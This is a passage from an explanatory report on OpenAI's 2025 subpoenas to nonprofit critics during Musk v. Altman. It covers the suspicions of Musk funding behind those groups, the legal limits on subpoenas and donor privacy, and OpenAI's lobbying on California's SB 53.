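Some of the criticism predated Musk's first lawsuit. Public Citizen, a consumer rights group, had asked Bonta to review OpenAI's nonprofit status early in 2024. After Musk sued, the group wrote again and cited his complaint as evidence, as it announced in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. The second letter and the complaint contained the same accusations because Public Citizen had read the complaint, which was public.

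The largest institutional challenge came in April 2025 from a coalition of more than 50 Californian organisations led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the coalition petitioned Bonta to halt the conversion until OpenAI's charitable funds were back under nonprofit control. It valued the assets at stake at up to $300 billion. That was roughly investors' valuation of the whole company, including the part they already owned, so it was an upper limit on the charity's share.

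The foundation makes grants to charities, so it had its own reason to care what happens when a very large charity gives up its main asset. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, told NBC News that OpenAI was in effect one of the largest nonprofit entities in history (*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025). The foundation also kept asking how much equity the nonprofit would get and who would govern it, which OpenAI's promise in May to keep nonprofit control did not settle.

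Fortune reported that former OpenAI employees made their own appeal to the attorneys general about two weeks after the coalition's petition. This was the open letter that Encode helped to organise, which Nobel laureates and civil society figures also signed. Ekō, an international group that runs online campaigns on corporate behaviour, also campaigned against the restructuring.

Tyler Johnston founded The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and was its only employee. Midas and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page account of how OpenAI had changed from a little-known nonprofit into a very valuable business. The account drew partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Midas also organised an open letter in which more than 10,000 signatories asked OpenAI to be transparent about the restructuring, according to *These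 nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

None of these organisations is a youth group like Encode, and they did not all want the same thing. Their arguments overlapped with one another and with Musk's because they all quoted the same founding documents. In December 2024 a lawyer in Bonta's office had also written to OpenAI citing clauses under which its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. Bonta was investigating OpenAI but had declined to join Musk's lawsuit, so a shared argument was poor evidence that Musk had supplied it.

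Musk's bid also conflicted with what some of the critics wanted. It would have given xAI and its partners control of OpenAI's technology, whereas Encode wanted the charity to keep that control.

### CANI, AB 501 and "Tesla Place"

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) gave OpenAI more reason for suspicion. This new group sponsored AB 501, a California bill introduced in February 2025 that in its original form could have blocked the restructuring. In March, the bill's author, Assemblymember Diane Papan, abruptly rewrote it, saying she needed more time to work on it.

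CANI was so new that it had not yet filed tax documents about its income. Its president was Jeffrey Mark Gardner, and state filings listed a lawyer at a prominent firm as its agent. Anyone whose business the bill threatened would have wanted to know who was funding CANI.

Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI and former chief of staff to Governor Newsom, wrote to CANI requesting a meeting and the names of its funders. She explained that several of CANI's positions "echo themes and language" found in Musk's efforts. Politico published the exchange on 1 May in *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) and found no other definite sign of a connection.

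CANI's spokesperson, Becky Warren, denied that Musk funded the group. She said its funders included Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who had filed the former employees' brief, and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in 2024. Musk had publicly questioned the finding that Balaji killed himself, and the family had appealed to him to look into it. This personally connects Musk to one of CANI's funders, but it isn't evidence that he gave CANI money or directed its work. Warren's list of funders was incomplete, however, so OpenAI could not tell from her answer who had paid for most of the campaign.

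In a letter to Bonta's office dated 15 May, OpenAI (2025) widened the accusation, blaming detractors, including Musk, for sponsoring a false account of the restructuring for commercial gain. It also tried to subpoena CANI, then took the matter to the California Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that enforces lobbying rules. O'Leary alleged "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act" and hidden ties to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025).

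Those are separate accusations. If CANI failed to report its lobbying properly, it broke the rules, and that would have justified a complaint whoever its donors were. Musk could have been one of those donors even if CANI reported everything properly.

OpenAI's evidence for the theory was sometimes very weak. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, the company called Gardner, who teaches people to pass the law school entrance test, a "prop" used to "hide the true identity" of an opponent. One of its clues was that he lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The San Francisco Standard found the owners, an elderly couple, who said that the street used to be called Tesla Street and that "Elon doesn't know anything about it", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

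A coincidence like this might justify asking the owners about it, which would have cleared it up. It became embarrassing because OpenAI had instead used it to support a serious accusation against a private person.

### Who paid the critics

O'Leary defended OpenAI's inquiries as a demand for openness. She said the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". She wanted to know whether their backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors in their sector", stakes that in this case could be worth billions of dollars.

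It was reasonable for OpenAI to want to know who funded its critics. A nonprofit that asks the state to restrict one company is less credible if a rival company is paying for the request. Outsiders often cannot check, because American public charities must publish their income but generally not their donors' names. OpenAI was also asking about more than Musk. A donor with shares in Anthropic or Google would also fit O'Leary's description, so a group could truthfully deny having any of Musk's money without answering her question.

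But Musk v. Altman was a lawsuit about Musk, and the existence of an unnamed donor does not show that the donor was Musk. Gizmodo reported that on a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, an OpenAI representative suggested that they were "funded by our competitors" and asked the funders to "reveal themselves". The known facts about the groups' funding support that suggestion unevenly.

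Encode's Calvin has said that Musk "doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him", in a statement that thezvi reproduced. Revanur also denied that Encode had hidden motives. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode's funding "has not been fully disclosed". Both statements about funding can be true, because Calvin ruled out only Musk as a donor, while Kwon wanted a full list of donors.

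OpenAI's main evidence against Encode was the brief Encode filed in December 2024, which made the group one of the first outsiders to support any part of Musk's case. The brief is weak evidence of a secret sponsor, because a group that lobbies for AI safety laws could be expected to object when a leading AI company planned to leave a charity's control. Encode had also told the court that no outsider paid for the brief.

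Musk had a real connection to the Future of Life Institute that OpenAI could ask about. He gave the institute $10 million or more, although it last received money from him in 2021, and he supported the 2023 pause. The institute is an exception among AI safety nonprofits. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quoted, found it amusing that anyone thought Musk funded them, because his foundation was notoriously tight-fisted.

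The last of Musk's money arrived three years before his first lawsuit and before OpenAI announced its plan, so he cannot have given it to support the lawsuit or oppose the plan. A past donor may still have some influence over a group, especially one that hopes for another gift, but OpenAI would have needed evidence that Musk had used that influence.

Musk could also have supported Encode indirectly through the institute. Neither Calvin's statement nor Kwon's establishes whether the institute ever gave Encode money, and the public would need a fuller list of Encode's funders to find out. A grant would show that the two groups were allies, but it would be evidence of Musk's involvement only if OpenAI could show that he had a say in it, years after his last known donation.

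**The Midas Project.** Johnston told Field that the group's tax return showed less than $75,000 in income for the previous year. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," he said. The figure covers 2024, before Midas published its report and open letter, so it does not rule out a later gift. But it fits a one-person organisation, and OpenAI could have looked it up before issuing the subpoena.

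Ekō depends on small donations from many people, so it is unlikely, though not impossible, that a billionaire secretly funds it. No evidence of such funding has emerged.

Bell said that the San Francisco Foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena to ask about the restructuring, and had told them then that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. Its petition had dozens of co-signatories, and concern about charitable assets is ordinary for a foundation. OpenAI did not have to believe this denial, but it needed some reason to doubt it, and it has not made one public.

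### What came out by the time of the trial

The trial made public years of Musk's private messages, where evidence of any secret sponsorship might have been expected to appear. It confirmed his contacts with Zuckerberg, but is not known to have revealed any payment, instruction or message linking him to the nonprofits' campaigns against the restructuring.

This absence is some evidence against a link, but it would be stronger evidence if the jury had been asked to look for one. The trial was about Musk's own donations, and even his $97 billion bid for OpenAI came up largely by accident. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which let in evidence about the bid and led to a pause in the trial. The next day, the judge said she would strike testimony about the bid from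 the man who manages Musk's money, according to *Musk fixer's testimony about $97bn bid for OpenAI will be struck* (Swift, 2026). Several nonprofits had also refused to hand over much of what OpenAI wanted, so their files were never fully searched.

OpenAI remained worried about Musk himself until the trial. In early April 2026, Kwon asked both attorneys general to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Documented events supported the request, including Musk's bid and his approach to Zuckerberg.

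The record supported narrower questions to the nonprofits. OpenAI had grounds to ask CANI who had paid for its campaign, and to ask the Future of Life Institute whether Musk had been involved since his last donation. It could fairly have asked Encode whether Musk had any part in its brief. It had no comparable grounds for suspecting the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō or Midas, beyond their opposition to something Musk also opposed.

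## The subpoenas of August to October 2025 and their legal limits

OpenAI had begun subpoenaing nonprofits by early August 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53. At least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas by 20 October, according to Field. One of them, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had worked with Encode on the *Not For Private Gain* letter. OpenAI also served at least three people individually.

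| Organisation | Date and manner of service | Individual also served | Earlier role in Musk v. Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Early August 2025. A sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home at dinner time. | Nathan Calvin, general counsel | Filed an amicus brief in December 2024 |
| The Midas Project | 19 August 2025. A process server called at Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma while he was away, and he received the papers by email. | Tyler Johnston, founder | Filed no brief |
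| LASST | Before 20 October 2025 | None known | Filed no brief of its own |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | Before the end of September 2025 | None known | None known |
| Ekō | Before 20 October 2025 | None known | Filed no brief |
| San Francisco Foundation | Before 20 October 2025 | None known | None known |
| Future of Life Institute | 2 October 2025 | Max Tegmark, president, in August | None known |

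Encode is the only one of the seven known to have filed a brief. Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, relied on that brief to defend the subpoena to Encode, arguing that outsiders who insert themselves into a lawsuit become subject to its normal procedures. That argument does not apply to LASST, Midas or Ekō. Michael Page, a former litigator whose posts thezvi reproduced, pointed out that none of the three had filed anything and that all three, like Encode, had campaigned publicly against the restructuring. Page was not neutral, since he used to work at OpenAI and later helped with the *Not For Private Gain* letter.

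Legally, the brief mattered less than this argument suggests, because a party can subpoena outsiders whether or not they have filed anything. Filing a brief also doesn't make all of the filer's documents relevant.

The visit to Calvin's home drew a lot of attention. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that Calvin received two subpoenas, the first addressed to Encode and the second to him. Kwon said OpenAI's law firm had used its standard vendor, that sheriff's deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin told Field that he was so surprised he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night.

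Subpoenas are normally delivered by hand. Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs subpoenas in federal lawsuits, requires someone to deliver a copy to the person named. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that Musk's side also tried this, with process servers and investigators making 11 attempts to reach a former interim chief executive of OpenAI before the magistrate judge let Musk use Federal Express.

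A possible legal reason for OpenAI to serve Calvin as well as Encode is that an employer may have no control over the messages on an employee's own phone. Serving him also meant that he personally, and not just the organisation, could be punished for ignoring the demand.

### What OpenAI asked for

Kwon published the requests in October 2025, and thezvi transcribed them. They refer separately to "You" and "ENCODE", which suggests that Kwon posted the version addressed to Calvin. In shortened form, OpenAI wanted documents and communications about:

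1. any involvement by Musk, or people acting for him, in the founding of Encode;
2. any involvement by Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Zuckerberg in Encode's advocacy, lobbying or public statements about OpenAI or the lawsuit;
3. any exchange with the same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit;
4. any donation, grant, loan or investment that Musk had made or considered making, directly or indirectly;
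5. all of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution;
6. OpenAI's governance or organisational structure, and any change to it;
7. SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any involvement by Musk;
8. any involvement by Musk in the open letter asking OpenAI to be transparent about the restructuring;
9. Musk's bid of February 2025, and any other bid for OpenAI or its assets.

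Six of these concern Musk, his alleged allies or a bid for OpenAI. The other three, on funders, governance and SB 53, would apply in full even if Encode had never had contact with Musk.

Those three requests differ in how much work they would have involved. OpenAI asked for documents "sufficient to show" who the funders were, a phrase lawyers use when they want enough evidence to establish a fact and do not need every email that mentions it. A list of donors might have been enough, so the request was easy to answer but very intrusive. OpenAI asked for all documents and communications on governance and SB 53, which would have been a large part of the files of a group that spent 2025 campaigning on both.

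Even the requests about alleged allies were broader than they first appear. OpenAI treated the Future of Life Institute as a possible channel for Musk's influence, so the third request covered anything that Encode and the institute had written to each other about OpenAI. Two nonprofits that both criticised the company would probably have had such correspondence whether or not Musk was involved.

Kwon also published the subpoena to Johnston. According to thezvi, it was mostly similar, with requests for all of the Midas Project's funding sources and everything on OpenAI's governance. OpenAI also requested Johnston's documents on any investment in OpenAI by a for-profit company, but did not ask him about SB 53.

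Most information about the other subpoenas comes from the recipients and their supporters. Field reported that OpenAI asked LASST for all its documents on SB 1047, the safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and on AB 501, the bill that could have blocked the restructuring. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said her subpoena contained a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, plus a demand for all the foundation's information on OpenAI's structure and governance. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, called the institute's subpoenas "quite broad".

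The recipients sometimes described a request's effect as if it were its wording. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. The request does not mention any of these people, but it would have covered every message about the bill, so Calvin was right about what he would have had to hand over.

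Johnston wrote that OpenAI had asked for what was, "practically speaking", a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public that Midas had spoken to about the restructuring. OpenAI had asked for correspondence rather than a list, but it could have compiled a list from that correspondence.

The first press account, published by the San Francisco Standard in September, made the demands seem narrower than they were. It described requests about Musk's part in founding Encode and about communications with him and Zuckerberg. Calvin said these were easy to answer because no such documents existed. He waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to publicise another request, which concerned that bill.

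### How a subpoena to an outsider works

The lawyer who issues a subpoena must notify the other parties before having it delivered. No judge checks the demand at this point, but Rule 45 requires the lawyer to take reasonable steps to avoid imposing undue burden or expense on the recipient. A court can penalise lawyers or parties who fail to do so, for instance by making them pay the recipient's legal fees.

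The recipient of a subpoena for documents can hand them over, negotiate a shorter list or object. To object, the recipient sends a written explanation to the lawyer who issued the subpoena within 14 days of service or by the date set for compliance, whichever comes first. A timely objection suspends the duty to produce the disputed documents, and the recipient doesn't have to go to court.

A recipient who wants a judge to settle the matter immediately can file a motion to quash, which asks the court to cancel the subpoena. The judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden or demands material the law protects from disclosure. A motion gives the recipient more certainty than an objection, but it costs more because lawyers have to argue it.

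Objecting to a subpoena in writing and on time is a normal part of the procedure. If the party that issued the subpoena still wants the documents, it has to file a motion to compel, and the recipient faces a court order to produce them only if the judge grants that motion. A recipient who disobeys the order can be held in contempt of court, as can one who ignores the subpoena from the start without an adequate excuse.

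A party normally files a motion to compel in the federal district where the recipient has to comply. That court can transfer the dispute to the judge in the main case if the recipient agrees or the circumstances are exceptional. OpenAI might therefore have had to file first in Oklahoma to enforce its demands on Johnston.

A judge who orders a nonparty to produce documents must also protect it from significant expense. The Ninth Circuit interpreted this requirement in *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013), which came out of the same litigation as the *Stormans* decision Encode had cited in its brief. Pharmacy owners challenging Washington State's rules on emergency contraception had subpoenaed Legal Voice, a women's rights nonprofit. The court held that $20,000 was a significant expense for Legal Voice, and that the pharmacy owners had to pay enough of it to make the remainder insignificant.

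Legal Voice also wanted the court to penalise the pharmacy owners for the breadth of their demands, but the Ninth Circuit refused. A subpoena can be too broad without being unreasonable enough to justify a penalty. Even if a judge had found OpenAI's demands far too broad, OpenAI might only have had to narrow them.

### Relevance and proportionality

Rule 26 sets the limits on what a party can demand. The information must be relevant to a claim or defence in the lawsuit, and the demand must be proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, courts consider six things:

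- the importance of the issues at stake;
- the amount of money in dispute;
- each side's access to the information;
- the parties' resources;
- how much the evidence would help to resolve the case;
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

The relevance standard is easy to meet. A document can be relevant without proving anything by itself, and OpenAI did not need proof that Musk was funding a group before subpoenaing it, since parties use discovery to find evidence they don't yet have. But the information must still bear on a claim in the lawsuit, even if a company has good commercial or political reasons for wanting it.

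A party that asks a court to order someone to hand over documents must first show that its requests are relevant and proportionate. The court applied this rule in *Agrawal v. Musk*, another lawsuit in the same federal district, in which the plaintiffs wanted information about Musk's mobile phone. If OpenAI had asked a court to enforce its subpoena against Encode, it would have had to explain why each request mattered to the lawsuit.

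Trial courts have discretion over motions to compel and to quash, and can suspend compliance while they decide, according to Ninth Circuit decisions cited in *Order on Motion to Quash* (2026). That order comes from an unrelated dispute over government summonses. Courts can also order a party to produce evidence under restrictions on who may see it.

Rule 26 allows these protective orders only for good cause. Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge who handled discovery disputes in Musk v. Altman, had denied one a year earlier in *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Hixson, 2024), a copyright case about AI. Meta had asked him to prevent the plaintiffs from questioning Zuckerberg under oath. A recipient therefore could not assume that a judge would block a demand just because it was unwelcome.

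Courts usually give more weight to the burden on outsiders than on the parties, who have a stake in the result. They can also refuse a request if the party making it could get the information more cheaply or conveniently elsewhere. This was a problem for OpenAI because Musk was a party to the lawsuit and his records would show whom he had paid.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's possible funding of the nonprofits would matter to the lawsuit, especially when the suspected links were so speculative. That may be too dismissive of the questions about Musk, since by August 2025 the judge had allowed OpenAI's counterclaims over his alleged campaign against the company. Doubt about relevance is a much stronger objection to the questions about other donors.

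### Freedom of association

Advocacy groups have an additional protection under the First Amendment. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state demanded the names of the NAACP's members in Alabama. When the civil rights organisation refused, a state court held it in contempt and fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court reversed the decision. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats, and the Court reasoned that people would be less willing to join if the state could find out who they were.

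The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies, but a company needs a court to enforce a subpoena. The Ninth Circuit therefore applied the amendment to discovery between private parties in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). Two couples challenging Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, had sought the internal communications of the campaign that promoted it.

The *Perry* test has two steps. First, the group must show that disclosure would probably discourage people from joining or speaking freely, or would lead to harassment. The Proposition 8 campaigners did this with sworn statements that they would be less willing to take part in future campaigns if they had to disclose their internal messages. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant, a higher standard than ordinary relevance under Rule 26. It must also show that it has tailored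 the request carefully and cannot get the information any other way. The couples failed the second step, so the campaign kept its messages private.

The decision protected only messages among the core group of people who planned the campaign's strategy. Encode's internal discussions about how to pass SB 53 fit this description well, but Calvin's emails to a legislator's office might not. Even if those emails were unprotected, OpenAI would have had to show that they were relevant to Musk's lawsuit.

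Midas had relied on confidential sources for *The OpenAI Files*, so it might also have claimed a journalist's qualified protection for them. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1977), the federal appeals court that covers Oklahoma allowed a documentary filmmaker who was not a party to the lawsuit to claim that protection. Johnston, who had published a long investigative account, could have made a similar argument.

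The Supreme Court strengthened the protection for donors on 29 April 2026, about six months after the dispute over OpenAI's subpoenas became public. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, for information about its donors. The justices held unanimously that the subpoena had already injured First Choice by burdening its freedom of association, even though no court had enforced it. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, explain that the court considered the subpoena likely to deter donors as soon as the attorney general issued it. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) notes that First Choice could therefore challenge the subpoena in federal court without waiting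 for a state court to order compliance.

Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion drew on *NAACP v. Alabama* as the starkest example of how forced disclosure can restrain association, according to Religion Unplugged's *SCOTUS Unanimously Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers In NJ Case*. He also wrote that demands for donor information can discourage association even if only officials see it, as Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) reports. This weakens a common answer to privacy objections, that a protective order can keep the names out of the press.

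The ruling would not have settled a dispute between Encode and OpenAI, because it concerned a government investigator and the right to bring a lawsuit. The justices did not decide whether the attorney general could eventually have the donors' names, and the formal judgment in the U.S. Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) sent the case back to the appeals court. Encode also didn't have First Choice's procedural problem, because anyone who receives a federal civil subpoena can object immediately or ask a federal judge to quash it. The reasoning about donors would have helped Encode most, because it makes the first step of *Perry* easier to meet.

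### Musk's money and SB 53 as test cases

The fourth request to Encode, about contributions from Musk, was the most defensible because it had a plausible connection to a claim in the lawsuit. OpenAI had accused Musk in its counterclaims of a long campaign to damage the company. If he had secretly paid a nonprofit to oppose the restructuring, the payment could have been evidence of that campaign.

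The request would also have been easy to answer. Encode could have searched its accounts and correspondence for Musk and his representatives and, if it found nothing, said so in one sentence. OpenAI could ask Musk for the same information, but a litigant does not have to take an opponent's word about secret payments, and the supposed recipient is an obvious party to ask.

The First Amendment objection is fairly weak here. Asking whether Musk, the plaintiff, gave Encode money does not expose its other donors. Page, who strongly criticised the subpoenas, accepted that OpenAI could seek information from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment if it had good grounds and kept its requests narrow. Even thezvi, who thought OpenAI had behaved terribly, called this request "relatively well-scoped".

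OpenAI could have worded the request more narrowly. It asked for all documents about any "potential" gift, which might include an email in which a colleague joked about asking Musk for money. A judge might also have postponed the request if it concerned only the counterclaims and the court was leaving those for later. Otherwise, a judge would probably have enforced a version limited to actual payments and serious offers.

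The seventh request, about SB 53, is much harder to connect to Musk's lawsuit, which concerned his donations and OpenAI's promises to remain a charity. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it does not determine who controls OpenAI. The bill would also have applied to developers of comparable models, such as Musk's xAI, so it would have been an unlikely way for him to attack a competitor.

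OpenAI asked for all documents and communications about SB 53, "including" those about Musk. It could have argued that Musk might have supported the bill to burden the company. That would justify asking about his involvement, but the request was not limited to it.

Kwon replied that "all" is standard language, and that lawyers on both sides then negotiate, object and narrow what the recipient will produce. He was right that lawyers often start with broad requests. But even without "all", the request would have covered documents about SB 53 that had nothing to do with Musk. Rule 45 also requires the lawyer who issues a subpoena to avoid imposing an undue burden. A recipient without a lawyer might not know that the wording was only an opening position.

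Producing documents about the bill would have been a much greater burden than producing documents about any funding from Musk. Encode sponsored the bill, so its staff would have had to search months of drafts, messages and meeting notes, and a lawyer would have had to check them for protected material. Courts also consider the parties' resources, and OpenAI was much richer than Encode. The documents would have contributed little or nothing to resolving Musk's claims.

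*Perry* further weakens the request. Encode's internal messages about how to get a bill passed closely resemble what the Ninth Circuit protected there. OpenAI was lobbying over the same bill, so Encode's staff had an obvious reason to write less freely if OpenAI's lawyers might read their messages. OpenAI would then have had to show that the documents were highly relevant to a lawsuit about a charity's promises, which it could hardly have done. A judge would almost certainly have rejected the request or limited it to Musk's involvement.

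The demand for all of Encode's funders is harder to judge than either of these. OpenAI could argue that Musk's money might have reached Encode through another donor, so a denial that he gave directly would not be enough. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary told the San Francisco Standard that the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations", a much wider purpose than identifying Musk's money. A litigant has no general right to learn who funds its critics. As a compromise, a judge could have asked Encode for a sworn statement that it had received nothing from Musk or anyone it knew to be acting for him.

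### The magistrate judge's ruling of August 2025

In August 2025 the magistrate judge in Musk v. Altman, a federal judicial officer who often handles discovery disputes for the main judge, restricted OpenAI's discovery about Musk's bid. Critics later cited the ruling as support for the nonprofits, but it concerned OpenAI's dispute with Meta and Musk.

OpenAI served a subpoena on Meta on 18 June. Meta objected on 2 July, and the two sides discussed it four times, according to Quartz's *Elon Musk asked Mark Zuckerberg to help in bid for OpenAI*. On 9 July the court ruled that Musk's bid for OpenAI was relevant to the first phase of the case, because it might be inconsistent with his theory of why OpenAI was liable.

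OpenAI then asked the court to make Meta produce its documents. Meta replied that OpenAI should get them from Musk and xAI. Musk's lawyers said that he and xAI had already handed over documents about the bid, and that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case, as Malay Mail (2025) reported on 27 August. OpenAI asked the judge to reject their objections.

Two days later, Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that the magistrate judge had blocked further discovery into the bid. OpenAI would have to wait before it could investigate the offer or any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg. Field quotes the judge as saying that he was reconsidering his earlier permission after seeing "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was trying to justify with it.

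The reported parts of the ruling do not mention Encode or any of the other nonprofits. Calvin described the ruling fairly when he wrote that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI "more broadly" for its conduct in discovery. In the argument with Kwon, thezvi overstated the ruling by writing as if the judge had admonished OpenAI for what it demanded from Encode.

The ruling made parts of the subpoenas harder to enforce. The ninth request to Encode was about Musk's bid, and the second and third covered Meta and Zuckerberg. If OpenAI had to wait for Meta's own evidence on these subjects, it would have struggled to explain why a small nonprofit should produce evidence sooner. The judge's concern about scope suggests that the requests about governance and SB 53 might also have been hard to enforce, though he did not rule on those requests.

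OpenAI still served a subpoena on the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, about five weeks after the ruling.

### Encode's refusal

Encode's lawyers sent a written objection, and Encode produced no documents. According to Goldman, Calvin said Encode would not hand anything over because Musk did not fund it. That explains only part of the refusal, since OpenAI had also asked about other donors, SB 53 and OpenAI's governance. Calvin was more precise in his own posts, saying that Encode had no communications with Musk to produce and had objected to handing over its private communications because OpenAI had no legal right to them.

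Kwon gave a broadly consistent account, saying that Calvin's lawyer had denied having materials in response to some requests and had refused to respond to others. But Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection, while Kwon said the lawyers on both sides had dealt with each other civilly and professionally. Both could be right if the lawyers' exchanges took place before Encode sent its objection.

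OpenAI is not known to have asked a court to enforce any of its subpoenas to the seven nonprofits or the three individuals, and no judge is known to have ruled on them. It pursued other subpoenas in the same lawsuit more persistently. It took Meta to court within about two months of serving the company with a subpoena. In September it complained to the judge that Shivon Zilis and Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, had not complied with theirs, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk associates Zilis, Birchall must produce documents as depositions loom* (2025). Birchall's records were also a more direct way to find out whether Musk had paid any of the nonprofits.

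OpenAI may have decided that Encode's denial answered the question about Musk, or that it would lose an argument over the rest. The first explanation fits poorly with Kwon's complaint on 10 October that most of OpenAI's questions "still haven't been answered". He wrote in the same thread that discovery was closed, only eight days after OpenAI served the Future of Life Institute. The local rules of the federal court in Northern California normally give a party seven days after fact discovery ends to file a motion to compel.

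## The public dispute of October 2025 over intimidation

No judge ruled on OpenAI's subpoenas to the nonprofits, so the two sides argued about them in the press and on X. The San Francisco Standard published the first account in September 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. Al-Sibai's *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI* reports that Calvin told the newspaper he had received strange phone calls for several days before a deputy served him in Washington, DC. At that point he mostly blamed OpenAI's judgment. He thought its leaders were in a "paranoid bubble", with Meta trying to poach their staff and Musk seemingly out to get them, and had begun to see these enemies behind people who merely disagreed with them.

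Calvin's thread on X on 10 October was much harsher. He wrote that OpenAI had used Musk's lawsuit as a "pretext" to intimidate its critics. His main new evidence was OpenAI's request for his communications about SB 53, which Newsom had signed on 29 September, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

Calvin told Goldman that he had waited to speak publicly because he didn't want the last weeks of negotiation over SB 53 to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. He said he spoke up because Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, then wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "worked to improve" the bill, which did not match what Calvin had seen. The delay probably helped the bill, but it also meant that the public watched OpenAI lobby that summer without knowing that the company had demanded files from the bill's sponsor.

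Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project replied with his own thread, which thezvi reproduced. He wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He was particularly annoyed that OpenAI had boasted of holding "listening sessions" with civil society about the restructuring, then sent him legal demands over an open letter he had organised with many of the same groups. He guessed that OpenAI might have wanted to find out whom it needed to buy off, or to overwhelm his group with paperwork just before the attorneys general decided on the restructuring.

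Johnston later said in an interview that it was "a bit scary" for such a valuable company to have his address, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*. That headline makes the visit sound worse than it was, since Field reported that the caller was a process server from an Oklahoma firm, Smoking Gun Investigations.

### OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53

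Calvin's accusation is more serious if OpenAI was fighting SB 53 when it asked for the sponsor's documents. Kwon denied that it was, writing that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on harmonising the bill with other standards.

The best evidence on this point is a letter from Lehane to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, the month in which Calvin and Johnston received their subpoenas. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) did not mention SB 53 by name. He asked California to treat a developer as compliant with its requirements if the developer had either signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI models, or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

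OpenAI would have qualified almost immediately. In the same letter, Lehane noted that the company had announced it would sign the European code and had committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models.

He had some reasonable arguments. Federal evaluators can use sensitive information and national security expertise that a state lacks. OpenAI (2025) published a summary of the letter the next day. In it, the company warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and that small companies could not afford compliance costs that large ones could.

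But Lehane's proposal would have counted a company as compliant for signing a commitment, whether or not the company kept it. An agreement to let a federal agency test models also would not necessarily make any information public, while SB 53 was largely about making developers publish their safety plans.

Calvin said the letter was an attempt to "gut" the bill by waiving its requirements for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. He slightly simplified the proposal, which required a formal agreement, but he was right about its likely effect. Kwon's denial is accurate only in that Lehane did not ask Newsom to veto SB 53. Zeff reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025) that OpenAI's policy staff had lobbied against the bill because they preferred uniform federal rules.

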